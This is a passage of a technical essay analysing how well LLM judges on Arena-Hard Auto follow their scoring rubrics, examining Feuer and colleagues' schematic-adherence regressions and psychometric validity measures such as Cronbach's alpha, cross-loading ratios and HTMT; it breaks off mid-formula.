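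Feuer and colleagues conclude that most of the variance in judgments has no known cause, because an average of about 55% is unexplained across four judges. But the judges differ widely. More than half of the variance is explained for both OpenAI models, and choosing four different judges would change the average a lot. The 55% figure also matches the mean of the four judges' results without reasoning, although QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model are both designed to reason before they answer.

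Reasoning reduced unexplained variance by about 8 percentage points for QwQ-32B and by 17 to 20 points for the DeepSeek model. Feuer and colleagues call the improvement modest, but the DeepSeek model's R² more than doubled. Even with reasoning on, both judges had lower schematic adherence than GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and generally weaker model.

The polynomial model improves R² by only 0.02 to 0.04. This gain is probably real, because fifteen useless terms would raise R² by about 0.003 if each regression used about 5,000 verdicts (500 prompts for ten models). But the polynomial model can miss rules that a sensible judge might use, as the tie-breaking example shows.

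Comparisons between judges also depend on which answers they scored. R² tends to be higher when answers differ more in quality, because obvious wins and losses move all the scores and the verdict together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar effect for KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied.

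However, the choice of models doesn't seem to explain the gaps between Feuer and colleagues' judges. The three settings without reasoning use three different sets of models, but QwQ-32B's results without reasoning differ by less than one percentage point and the DeepSeek model's by about three. GPT-4o-mini and the DeepSeek model differ by more than 60 points. This comparison is only approximate because Feuer and colleagues don't state which settings produced each figure.

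### How the judge weights the criteria

R² doesn't show which criteria count most in a judge's verdict, or whether their importance changes between tasks. Feuer and colleagues define three further measures for this, all based on the linear model's weights.

Weight disparity is the standard deviation of the weights' absolute values divided by their mean:

$$WD = \frac{\sigma(|\beta|)}{\mu(|\beta|)}$$

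It is 0 if all five criteria have equal weight and 2 if only one criterion counts.

Weight entropy measures how evenly the judge spreads its weight over the criteria:

$$WE = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{|\beta_j|}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} |\beta_\ell|}$$

Shannon entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is about 1.61 for five equal weights and 0 if only one criterion counts. Both measures ignore the sign of a weight, so neither would reveal a judge that penalised correctness.

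Context stability measures whether the weights stay the same across types of question. It requires sorting the questions into $c$ clusters and fitting a separate set of weights $\beta^{(i)}$ to each:

$$CS = 1 - \frac{1}{c(c-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert \beta^{(i)} - \beta^{(j)} \rVert_2$$

Context stability is 1 minus half the average distance between two clusters' weights. Suppose a judge gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and style 0.2 on coding questions, and the reverse on creative writing. The distance between these weights is 0.85, so context stability is about 0.58.

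Feuer and colleagues report no results for any of these measures. Context stability would have been the most useful, because the five-criterion prompt tells the judge to consider how much each criterion matters for each task. A judge that follows this instruction should have lower context stability, and a regression with one set of weights for all questions will then underestimate how closely its verdicts follow its scores.

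### Do low values mean that judges ignore the rubric?

Feuer and colleagues write that "many popular judges fail to implement rubrics as instructed", and that the rubric plays a limited role in verdicts it ought to dominate. The results support the narrower claim that no single simple formula turns these judges' criterion scores into their verdicts. Weights that vary by task, differences between reruns and missing labels could all account for some of the unexplained variance. There is also no human baseline, so it's hard to say whether 26% unexplained variance is a lot.

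A low R² can also come from poor criterion scores rather than poor verdicts. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of grading second-language writing, GPT-4.1's overall scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings of complexity, while its complexity scores reached only 0.85. For Qwen 2.5, the corresponding correlations on another criterion, willingness, were 0.75 and 0.46. If the judges on Arena-Hard Auto behave similarly, some of their verdicts may reflect the criteria better than their criterion scores do.

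The five-criterion prompt asks for every score in one response, so the scores may also interfere with one another. Feuer and colleagues address this with six extra settings, in which judges consider only correctness, conciseness or style. The models' scores changed dramatically but their ranking stayed largely the same, and the researchers conclude that their findings aren't an artefact of joint scoring. The stable ranking doesn't support that conclusion for schematic adherence, because it doesn't show that separate criterion scores would predict the overall verdict equally badly. The extra settings also leave out completeness and safety, so they can't be used to redo the five-criterion regression.

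### Has anyone repeated the measurement?

All four judges are old by December 2026 standards, and no one appears to have published a replication with current judges or on another benchmark. Feuer and colleagues call for replication on other benchmarks.

The 2026 paper by Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar uses the same benchmark and the same four judges as the 2025 paper and cites its range of 0.10 to 0.74, but it isn't a replication. It aims to limit the effect of biases by compressing a judge's scores and adding random noise, and it uses $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ to measure how far verdicts depart from the rubric. It attributes large departures mainly to the benchmark's design rather than to individual judges, a somewhat different diagnosis from the 2025 paper's. Zhu also discusses the 2025 paper, but only its use of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency.

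*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, is the closest thing to a repetition. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had 21 judges pick the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 datasets. The judges included Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, several Qwen3.5 models and the distilled DeepSeek model from the 2025 study. In separate calls, each judge also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and humour. It made each of these comparisons twice, swapping the order of the answers, and the researchers analysed only those that came out the same both times.

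Cao and colleagues then predicted each judge's overall choice from its attribute comparisons with a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the judge picks answer A. For the 19 judges in the main analysis, the predictions were right about 82% of the time on average. Results for individual judges are available for four models:

| Judge | Choices predicted correctly | After adding a six-attribute rubric |
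|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 79.4% | 76.2% |

These percentages are accuracies, not R² values, and random guessing would already get about half of the choices right. As a rough conversion, if a judge picks A and B equally often, predictions with 82% accuracy have a correlation of 0.64 with its actual choices, which gives an R² of about 0.41. That would put the average judge near QwQ-32B in the 2025 results. But Cao and colleagues exclude ties, don't distinguish slight from strong preferences, and use far more attributes than the 2025 study, so the conversion can't show whether newer judges have higher schematic adherence.

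The larger Qwen3.5 models were more predictable, which may mean that stronger judges are more coherent. However, Cao and colleagues had used Qwen3.5-27B to screen the pairs, keeping those on which its judgments were stable, and this may have made its choices easier to predict.

For each judge and dataset, the rubric listed the six attributes that carried the most weight in predicting the dataset's reference labels, which are mostly human preferences. With the rubric, all four judges agreed with those labels more often, but their choices became 2.6 to 3.5 points harder to predict from their original attribute comparisons. The judges had made those comparisons without the rubric, so it may have changed how they understood the attributes. It may also have led them to combine the attributes in a less linear way. In either case, a rubric can bring a judge closer to the desired verdicts while lowering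 a measure that resembles schematic adherence.

Cao and colleagues also provide information about weights that the 2025 paper lacks. When they fitted each half of the data separately, each judge's weights were very similar across the halves, with reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99. Different judges' weights had an average correlation of only 0.61. For example, empathy had more weight than correctness for Gemma-3-27B, while formatting had the largest positive weight for Mistral-Small-24B. Each judge therefore seems to have its own stable weighting, although the weights of overlapping attributes are hard to separate.

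Cao and colleagues also tried predicting each judge's verdicts from the majority view of 19 judges on each attribute instead of the judge's own attribute comparisons, and average accuracy hardly changed (0.820 against 0.822). The majority view has fewer gaps than any single judge's comparisons, which may have offset some loss of accuracy. Still, a judge can show high schematic adherence without using its own criterion scores to reach the verdict, because both can reflect qualities of the answers that most judges notice.

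## What can the unexplained part of a verdict consist of?

A judge can follow its rubric exactly and still have low schematic adherence, because the five-criterion prompt asks for weights that change with the task. Feuer and colleagues (2026) write that a low value means that verdicts depart from the rubric in ways that no weighting of the criteria can capture, but this is true only of a single weighting applied to every prompt.

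A judge can also break its rubric and still have high schematic adherence. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) had LLM judges compare answers on five pass-or-fail criteria, under a rule that allows a winner only if it Pareto-dominates the other answer. The judges sometimes named a winner that the rule didn't support. In all 577 such cases where the choice stayed the same after the answers swapped positions, they chose the answer that passed more criteria, although the instructions banned deciding by count. Counting criteria is close to adding up scores with equal weights, so a regression would predict these verdicts well.

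Unexplained variance has at least five possible causes: weights that change with the task, missing labels, random variation between runs, the conversion of labels into numbers, and considerations outside the rubric. Only the last clearly means the judge did not follow the rubric.

### Weights that change with the task

Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half ask for a story. The judge's verdict equals its correctness score on code and its style score on stories. Each score is −1 (answer A is better) or +1 (answer B is better), and all four combinations of the two scores are equally common for both kinds of prompt.

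| Correctness | Style | Verdict on code | Verdict on a story | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The best single formula gives correctness and style a weight of 0.5 each. Its prediction is off by 1 in four of the eight cases, so the squared errors add up to 4. The squared distances of the verdicts from their mean add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. Half of the variance is unexplained although the judge followed the prompt. Adding squares and products of the scores doesn't help, because the same pair of scores leads to opposite verdicts on code and stories, and the regression doesn't include the type of prompt.

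If correctness $c$ and style $s$ have equal variance and a correlation of $r$, the best prediction is still their average, and

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Var}\left(\frac{c+s}{2}\right)}{\text{Var}(o)} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

The more alike the two scores are, the less it matters which of them decides the verdict. With five uncorrelated criteria of equal variance, each deciding a fifth of the prompts, R² falls to 0.2. Smaller changes in weighting lower R² much less. A judge that weights correctness 70% and style 30% on code, and the reverse on stories, leaves only 14% of the variance in its verdicts unexplained, even if the two scores are uncorrelated.

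Feuer and colleagues' 2024 paper provides some evidence on real correlations through a factor analysis (a method of inferring latent factors) of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. The published results imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style and about −0.03 between correctness and conciseness. Completeness correlates with both correctness and style even more strongly than those two correlate with each other. By the formula above, a judge that switched between correctness and style would leave about 10% of the variance unexplained, and one that switched between correctness and conciseness would leave about 52%.

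Changing weights can therefore explain a lot only if conciseness or safety often decides the verdict. This seems unlikely for conciseness, because in the same 2024 paper, models' conciseness scores correlated with their overall scores at an average of only 0.11 across four judges. However, GPT-4o isn't one of the judges in the 2025 study, and the 2024 prompt didn't tell judges to weight the criteria by task.

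One check is to fit separate weights for each type of prompt. If R² is much higher within coding prompts and within writing prompts than in the pooled data, changing weights account for some of the unexplained variance. This check needs groups large enough to avoid overfitting. Arena-Hard Auto has two prompts from each of 250 topics, so ten models supply only 20 comparisons per topic. The polynomial model has 21 parameters and could fit 20 verdicts perfectly even if the scores were meaningless.

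Another check is to delete the weighting instruction and see whether R² rises. No one has published either test. In the closest result, from 2024, Feuer and colleagues replaced the benchmark's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the ranking of models barely changed. This is weak evidence that the judge doesn't adapt its weights much to the subject, since a ranking can stay the same for many other reasons.

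### Missing labels that become ties

The artificial ties that the 2025 study recorded wherever a label was missing can lower R² or raise it.

Missing overall verdicts lower R² if the program counts them as ties and the criterion scores are still present. If the average verdict is a tie and a random fraction $m$ of the verdicts is missing, R² falls to $(1 - m)$ times its true value. For example, a true R² of 0.74 would come out as 0.44 with 40% of verdicts missing. R² falls further if the average verdict is far from a tie.

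If the whole response is unreadable, all six labels become ties together. This doesn't change the correlations between them when wins and losses balance, because the added ties sit at the average of every variable. But if the baseline usually wins, the added ties form a separate cluster in which scores and verdict agree perfectly, which can make the judge appear to follow its scores more closely than it does. Suppose a score and the verdict have a true correlation of 0.3, which gives an R² of 0.09, and both average one standard deviation away from a tie. If 40% of responses are unreadable, the correlation rises to (0.3 + 0.4)/(1 + 0.4) = 0.5, and R² to 0.25.

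The failure rates that Feuer and colleagues report suggest that when one of the DeepSeek model's responses failed, it usually failed as a whole. In setting 1, for example, the rates for the five criteria all lie between 13.3% and 13.7%. But they report no failure rate for the overall verdict. The verdict comes last, so a response that broke off early could contain all five scores and no verdict. They also mention multiple imputation, which fills gaps with plausible values estimated from the rest of the data, but they don't explain how this fits with recording ties.

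Missing verdicts are unlikely to explain most of the DeepSeek model's low R². If wins and losses were balanced, 83% of its verdicts would have to be missing to lower an R² of 0.74 (GPT-4o-mini's value) to the DeepSeek model's 0.126. Missing verdicts may, however, have affected the apparent benefit of reasoning. Labels on one of the paper's charts suggest that the comparison with and without reasoning is between settings 2 and 3. The DeepSeek model's failure rate fell from 17% to 8% with reasoning on, while its R² rose from 0.126 to 0.292. QwQ-32B's R² also rose, but its failure rate was below 1% in both settings, so its improvement has some other cause.

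GPT-3.5-Turbo's missing safety scores are probably less harmful, because a tie is a reasonable way to record "N/A". A simple check for the other judges is to drop every response with a missing label, refit the regression, and report how many overall verdicts were missing.

### Random variation between runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a judge can reach different verdicts on the same pair of answers. If this randomness affected the verdicts but not the criterion scores, it would limit R². For example, if it caused 20% of the variance in a judge's verdicts, no formula based on the criterion scores could explain more than 80%.

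But the five-criterion prompt asks for the scores and the verdict in one response, which can give them the same random variation. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so if the judge happens to write that answer A is more correct, it becomes more likely to name A as the winner. In the extreme case, a judge could choose its correctness score at random and then copy it into the verdict. Its R² would be 1, although its verdicts would agree between runs only by chance.

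The cap therefore applies only to randomness that enters after the judge has written its scores, so one can't subtract a rerun figure, such as the 21% of outcomes that changed in Yorke's experiment, from the unexplained variance. Yorke's judge also used the official prompt and gave no criterion scores.

Answer order has a similar effect. When Cao and colleagues swapped the answers, their judges' comparisons stayed the same on average 79% of the time for factual accuracy and 69% for conciseness. A constant preference for the first answer wouldn't lower R², because it shifts every verdict by the same amount, which the regression's constant absorbs. A preference that appears only when the answers are close could lower R², unless it moved the scores and the verdict together.

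Scoring each criterion in a separate call would remove the shared randomness. Rao and Callison-Burch did this in their main runs to avoid halo effects. On Arena-Hard Auto, separate calls could lower R² even if the judge applied its rubric in the same way, so a drop wouldn't show that the judge had become less faithful to the rubric.

A better check is to run the five-criterion prompt twice. Researchers could then predict run 1's verdicts from run 1's scores, and again from run 2's scores. The gap between the two R² values would show how much of the apparent adherence comes from randomness shared within a run. The correlation between the two runs' verdicts would show how much of the verdict variance is stable.

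Feuer and colleagues ran the judgment step five times to measure this kind of variation for their 2026 paper on bias-bounded evaluation. They used the result to adjust their estimates of bias but didn't report how much of the unexplained variance it accounts for, though the data needed to work that out may already exist. Researchers can't always switch off the randomness. Luna, the cheaper OpenAI judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, runs only at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves its word choices partly random.

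### Labels as evenly spaced numbers

The regression treats the five labels as the numbers 1 to 5. This assumes that the step from a tie to "slightly better" is as large as the step from "slightly better" to "significantly better". A judge may not use the labels that way. It might reserve the strongest label for comparisons in which one answer is useless, or pick a winner whenever it detects a difference, however small.

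Even with evenly spaced labels, a verdict has to be a whole number, while the regression predicts decimals. Suppose a judge calculates a weighted sum of its scores and rounds it to the nearest label. If the sums follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one label, rounding leaves about 8% of the variance unexplained.

The loss is much larger if the judge uses fewer labels. Suppose it calculates the same weighted sum but answers only A>B or B>A. R² is then 2/π, or about 0.64, so 36% of the variance is unexplained even though the scores determine every verdict. GPT-4o-mini has less unexplained variance, at 26%, than this perfectly consistent judge. The squares and products in the polynomial model don't help if wins and losses are balanced, for the same reason they don't help with tie-breaking.

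Ordered logistic regression doesn't assume that the labels are evenly spaced. It still calculates a weighted sum, but it also estimates the cut-off points at which the verdict moves from one label to the next. If it predicted the verdicts much better than the linear model does, the labels would account for some of what the linear model leaves unexplained. Cao and colleagues' logistic regression is the two-label version, and it doesn't penalise a judge for expressing every preference equally strongly.

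### Considerations outside the rubric

The five-criterion prompt tells the judge to use no other criteria and not to favour longer answers or answers that resemble its own style. A judge that favours them anyway violates the prompt, but this preference adds to the unexplained variance only if it affects the verdict other than through the criterion scores. If the judge scores longer answers higher on correctness and completeness, and prefers them because of those scores, its R² can be 1, leaving no unexplained variance to reveal the length bias.

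Feuer and colleagues (2024) tested what changes a judge's overall score. They altered the answers of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model in four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |

The judge gave short answers much lower scores even though the rubric rewards conciseness. But the model that shortened them had instructions to remove helpful tips and comments in code, so the shortened answers may have deserved lower scores for completeness. Sarcasm breaks the rubric's rule about a friendly tone. The results suggest this judge gives more weight to tone than to a factual error, which is worrying, but they don't show that it used criteria outside the rubric.

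One statistical check would be to add the length and formatting of the answers to the regression. If they improved its predictions, they would carry information about the verdict that the criterion scores lack. This wouldn't prove that the judge departed from the rubric, because a long answer may be more complete in ways that a rough five-level completeness score doesn't fully capture.

More convincing evidence would come from an experiment that changes only an answer's formatting and checks whether the verdict changes while the criterion scores stay the same. Feuer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment. They had a language model write variants of answers with almost the same meaning, and found that judges' sensitivity to these changes was "generally fairly large" and varied considerably between judges. This is decent evidence that judges react to presentation, but the analysis doesn't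 separate verdicts that changed alone from those that changed along with the criterion scores.

### Problems with the regression

The polynomial model always fits at least as well as the linear one, so schematic adherence includes any improvement the extra terms make by chance. Twenty meaningless predictors have an expected R² of 20/(n − 1), where n is the number of verdicts. This matters little with thousands of verdicts, but with 200 it is 0.10, which would be a serious problem for anyone fitting separate weights to small groups of prompts.

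Held-out R², calculated on data that was not used to fit the weights, is a better measure. Meaningless terms tend to lower it, and it can be negative if the formula predicts worse than the average verdict does. All comparisons for a prompt should stay on the same side of the split, because they share the baseline's answer and are not independent. Cao and colleagues used a similar method, cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

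$\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ is the relative size of the typical error, which is 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini. Feuer and colleagues mistakenly call it "unexplained variance" in 2025, and in 2026 the fraction of variance that comes from factors outside the rubric. The equivalent figure for the explained part is $\sqrt{0.738}$, or 0.86. The two add up to 1.37, so they can't be shares of the same whole. As the other causes show, unexplained variance also needn't come from outside the rubric.

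### Which causes can the published results exclude?

The published results rule out missing labels as a major cause of the unexplained variance for GPT-4o-mini and for QwQ-32B with reasoning on. Their criterion scores were missing only 0.06% and 0.6% of the time, yet 26% and 52% of the variance in their verdicts is unexplained. The overall verdict could in theory have been missing much more often, but that is unlikely for judges that almost always produced the other five labels.

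GPT-4o-mini could have followed its rubric perfectly and still have left 26% unexplained, and none of the other causes can be ruled out. Changing weights could account for up to about 10% if its scores are as closely related as GPT-4o's and conciseness and safety rarely decide the verdict. Rounding could add about 8%, or much more if the judge seldom uses the strongest labels. Tie-breaking or random variation could account for the rest. There is no direct evidence that these causes produced the 26%.

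The unexplained variance of QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model is harder to justify. The DeepSeek model's R² without reasoning is 0.095 to 0.126. A judge that based each verdict on a single criterion, rotating through five uncorrelated criteria of equal variance, would still have an R² of 0.2, so changing weights are probably not the whole explanation. The labels probably aren't either, since even a judge that used only two of them could reach 0.64. Several causes together could still produce such a low value.

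Cao and colleagues' results make it unlikely that this distilled model's verdicts are generally unrelated to its opinions about the answers. They predicted 82.4% of its choices, slightly above the average for their 19 judges, from its separate comparisons on 87 attributes. This corresponds to an R² of about 0.42 by the rough conversion used earlier. Differences between the two studies, such as the exclusion of ties and the much longer list of attributes, could have raised the figure.

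The most plausible explanation for the DeepSeek model's low R² is that the model struggles to give six labels in one response, especially with its reasoning off. Its many missing labels support this explanation. If so, the low R² reflects how this model handles this prompt more than how LLM judges perform in general.

Researchers could test most of these explanations without running a judge again; only random variation requires repeated runs. Feuer and colleagues have released code and a dataset for the 2025 study. If the dataset includes the individual judgments, researchers could test the other explanations by fitting separate weights for each type of prompt, dropping unreadable responses, trying ordered logistic regression, and adding answer length as a predictor.

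## How can one test whether criteria measure different things?

Schematic adherence doesn't show whether a judge tells its criteria apart. A judge that gave each answer the same score on all five criteria and as its verdict would have an R² of 1. Detecting this requires a test of discriminant validity, which is evidence that measures of different things differ. The test should check for factor collapse, in which criteria meant to be distinct receive scores so similar that they act as one or a few latent factors, which are variables that researchers infer from how several scores rise and fall together.

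Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, write that two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, corrected for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct things. They set no fixed limit, which seems right for rubrics because some qualities are in fact correlated. For example, an answer that leaves out half of what the user asked for will often be less correct as well.

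### The correlation matrix

The simplest test is to correlate the scores for each pair of criteria, which gives ten correlations for five criteria. Feuer and colleagues do this with Spearman correlations and interpret the high values, mostly above 0.93, as factor collapse.

Measurement error can hide an overlap by lowering the correlation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation $r_{xy}$ by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

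$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two scores' reliabilities, the share of each score's variance that isn't error. Suppose correctness and style scores correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.60. The corrected correlation is $0.60/\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.60}$, or about 0.93, so the two scores measure nearly the same thing.

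Averaging scores across questions can make distinct criteria look alike. Suppose each criterion score is the sum of the model's general quality, with a variance of 1, and an independent part specific to that answer and criterion, with a variance of 4. On single answers, correctness and style correlate at 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Averaging each model's scores over 500 questions shrinks the specific part's variance to 4/500, which raises the correlation to 1/1.008, or 0.99. Both correlations come from the same judge's scores, so readers need to know whether a correlation matrix uses single answers or model averages to interpret it.

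### Exploratory factor analysis

Exploratory factor analysis tries to account for all ten correlations at once. It treats each criterion score $x_j$ (rescaled to a variance of 1) as a weighted sum of $m$ latent factors plus a part of its own:

$$x_j = \lambda_{j1}F_1 + \dots + \lambda_{jm}F_m + u_j$$

The weights $\lambda$ are called loadings. With a single factor, the correlation between two criteria is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72.

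Eigenvalues help determine how many factors to keep. They show how the total variance of the scores is divided among uncorrelated combinations of them, with the first combination accounting for the largest possible share. If every pair of the five criteria correlates at $r$, the largest eigenvalue is $1 + 4r$ and the other four are $1 - r$. At $r = 0.8$ these are 4.2 and 0.2, so one combination accounts for 84% of the variance. If the criteria are uncorrelated, all five eigenvalues are 1.

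Under an old rule, researchers keep every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, but chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1 in any sample. Parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher generates many random datasets of the same size with no real correlations, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps only the factors in the real data whose eigenvalues are larger than random data would usually produce.

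Five scores can't support many factors, however well the judge separates its criteria, because they provide only 15 variances and covariances for estimating the model. According to *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020), a model with $p$ scores and $q$ factors has $p + pq - q(q-1)/2$ free parameters.

| Latent factors | Free parameters | Variances and covariances | Left over |
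|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | 15 | −2 |

A model with three factors has more unknowns than data. The general limit, known as the Ledermann bound, is

$$q \le \frac{2p + 1 - \sqrt{8p + 1}}{2}$$

which is about 2.3 for five scores. An equivalent check from R Documentation's *Ledermann Bound* is that $(p - q)^2$ must be at least $p + q$. Two factors pass (9 against 7) and three fail (4 against 8). Even the two-factor model is hard to refute. It leaves a single equation for the data to violate, the "pentad constraint" that *Algebraic Factor Analysis* traces to Kelley in 1935.

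Finding only one or two latent factors behind five criterion scores is therefore no evidence of collapse, because the method couldn't have found five. One factor that accounts for nearly all the variance would be better evidence. To test for five factors, researchers need several scores per criterion, for example from three differently worded questions about each. Those 15 scores would raise the limit to ten factors.

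Even then, factor analysis can't identify the cause of an overlap. A single dominant factor might come from a halo effect, or from answers that are good or bad in every respect.

### Comparing criteria across methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that testing whether measures differ takes at least two traits and at least two methods of measuring them. With one method, they wrote, there is "no way of distinguishing trait variance from unwanted method variance". For an LLM judge, the traits are the criteria, and the methods could be the judge and a panel of human raters. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

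1. Two measures of the same criterion by different methods correlate well above zero.
2. They correlate more highly than measures of different criteria by different methods.
3. They also correlate more highly than measures of different criteria by the same method.
4. The correlations between criteria follow the same pattern whichever method produced them.

One of Campbell and Fiske's examples resembles LLM judging quite closely. In a 1934 study, pupils rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test of the same four traits. The peer ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings of a trait correlated with the test of that trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. Campbell and Fiske saw strong effects of method and "almost total invalidity". The peer ratings alone would have suggested that courteous children are also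 honest. However, the association test had reliabilities of only 0.28 to 0.42, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The methods must also be independent. Two LLM judges with similar training might confuse correctness with style in the same way, and their agreement would then look like validity. Human raters also show halo effects. Campbell and Fiske cite Thorndike's 1920 finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, a correlation he considered unreasonable.

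Psychologists still use the approach, and in 2026 Marsh et al. extended it to correlations between latent factors. Feuer and colleagues cite Campbell and Fiske but calculate their statistics separately for each judge. They could make a partial comparison across judges with their existing data, because all four judges scored answers in setting 1. If the criteria measure different things, one judge's correctness scores should correlate more with another judge's correctness scores than with that other judge's style scores.

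### Cronbach's alpha

Alpha measures internal consistency, which is how far the items of a test agree in ranking the people who take it. In Feuer and colleagues' version, the items are the benchmark's questions and the test-takers are the models. For criterion $i$ and $n$ questions,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{s_T^2 - (s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2)}{s_T^2}$$

Here $s_j^2$ is the variance of the models' scores on that criterion for question $j$, and $s_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores over all the questions. If the questions rank the models alike, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the separate variances, and alpha approaches 1. If the questions are unrelated, the two are equal and alpha is 0.

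Alpha rises with the number of questions. If all the questions have the same variance and their average correlation is $\bar{\rho}$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar{\rho}}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

With an average correlation of 0.02 between questions, ten questions give an alpha of 0.17 and 500 questions give 0.91. A benchmark as long as Arena-Hard Auto will therefore have a high alpha on almost any criterion, as long as some models are a little better than others.

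Alpha can also be high when the criteria have completely collapsed into one. If a judge copied its correctness scores into the style column, style would have exactly the same alpha as correctness. A high alpha shows that the scores rank the models consistently, but we need other evidence to establish what they measure.

### The cross-loading ratio

The cross-loading ratio (CLR) compares a criterion's loading on its own latent factor with its largest loading on any other:

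$$\text{CLR}_i = \frac{\lambda_{ii}}{\max_{j \ne i} |\lambda_{ij}|}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the criterion reflects another factor as strongly as its own. Feuer and colleagues treat 2 as strong separation.

The ratio depends on how the factor axes are rotated, and the data can't settle which rotation to use. With two or more factors, every rotation fits the correlations equally well. For example, a criterion with loadings of 0.8 and 0.1 has a ratio of 8, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.64 and −0.49 and the ratio to 1.3. Feuer and colleagues don't state which rotation they used or how many factors they extracted. Their formula needs one factor per criterion, but a factor analysis of the five criterion scores can identify only two.

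Rönkkö and Cho also treat cross-loadings as a separate question from discriminant validity. If the rotation allows factors to correlate, a criterion can load on only one factor even when that factor correlates at 0.95 with another. *Discriminant Validity Assessment and Heterotrait-monotrait Ratio of Correlations (HTMT)*, a guide for users of the statistics program SmartPLS, calls checking cross-loadings outdated for the related models that the program fits, because a simulation study found that it doesn't reliably detect overlap.

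### The heterotrait–monotrait ratio

The same guide recommends the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT), which Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt proposed in 2015. It divides the average correlation between items of two different criteria by the average correlation between items of the same criterion. In Rönkkö and Cho's simplified notation,

$$\text{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\bar{r}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\bar{r}_{ii}\, \bar{r}_{jj}}}$$

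Suppose correctness scores on different questions have an average correlation of 0.50, style scores on different questions have 0.40, and correctness on one question and style on another have 0.42. Then

$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{0.42}{\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.40}} = \frac{0.42}{0.447} = 0.94$$

This value is above the usual threshold of 0.85, so the scores don't separate the two criteria. A correctness score on one question predicts the style score on another about as well as a style score would.

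Rönkkö and Cho prove that HTMT equals an older statistic, the correlation between the two total scores corrected for unreliability, with a standardised form of alpha as the measure of reliability. With three questions in the example above, the totals correlate at 0.664 and the two alphas are 0.750 and 0.667. Dividing 0.664 by the square root of 0.750 × 0.667 gives 0.94 again.

HTMT assumes that every question reflects its criterion equally strongly. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) say this is unlikely to hold in most empirical studies. Their alternative, *HTMT2*, relaxes the assumption but works only if all the correlations are positive. Rönkkö and Cho also consider HTMT inferior because it assumes equal strength, and they prefer to estimate the correlation with a factor model. However, a simulation study, *Heuristics versus statistics in discriminant validity testing* (2019), found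 HTMT robust as an estimate of the corrected correlation. The threshold is a convention, and some researchers use 0.90.

Feuer and colleagues average the absolute values of the correlations, which matters more than this dispute. They write that this matches the conventional definition, but Rönkkö and Cho's formula keeps the signs. The difference is large when there are few models, and Set V1 contains only twelve, including the baseline. Across twelve models, two unrelated sets of scores have an average absolute correlation of about 0.25 by chance. If all the scores were unrelated, all three averages in the formula would be about 0.25 and HTMT would be about 1, falsely indicating total overlap. Averages of the signed correlations would be close to 0, which would at least show that the data were mostly noise.

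HTMT also depends little on how the judge scores any single answer. With 500 questions, a correctness score can be paired with a style score in 250,000 ways, and only 500 of those pairs involve the same question. The ratio therefore mostly measures whether models that are more correct on some questions have better style on others. If the most accurate models also write best, HTMT could be near 1 even when the judge separates the two criteria perfectly on every answer.

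### The psychometric validity index

Feuer and colleagues combine alpha, CLR and HTMT into a single score. Each is first converted to a scale from 0 to 1, with anything outside that range cut off at the nearest end:

$$\alpha^{\text{norm}}_i = \frac{\alpha_i - 0.70}{0.25}, \qquad \text{CLR}^{\text{norm}}_i = \text{CLR}_i - 1, \qquad \text{HTMT}^{\text{norm}}_i = 1 - \frac{\overline{\text{HTMT}}_i}{0.85}$$

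Here $\overline{\text{HTMT}}_i$ is the criterion's average HTMT with the other four. (The paper's main text misprints this term as a constant, but the appendix gives it in full.) The two measures of separation are then combined in a harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

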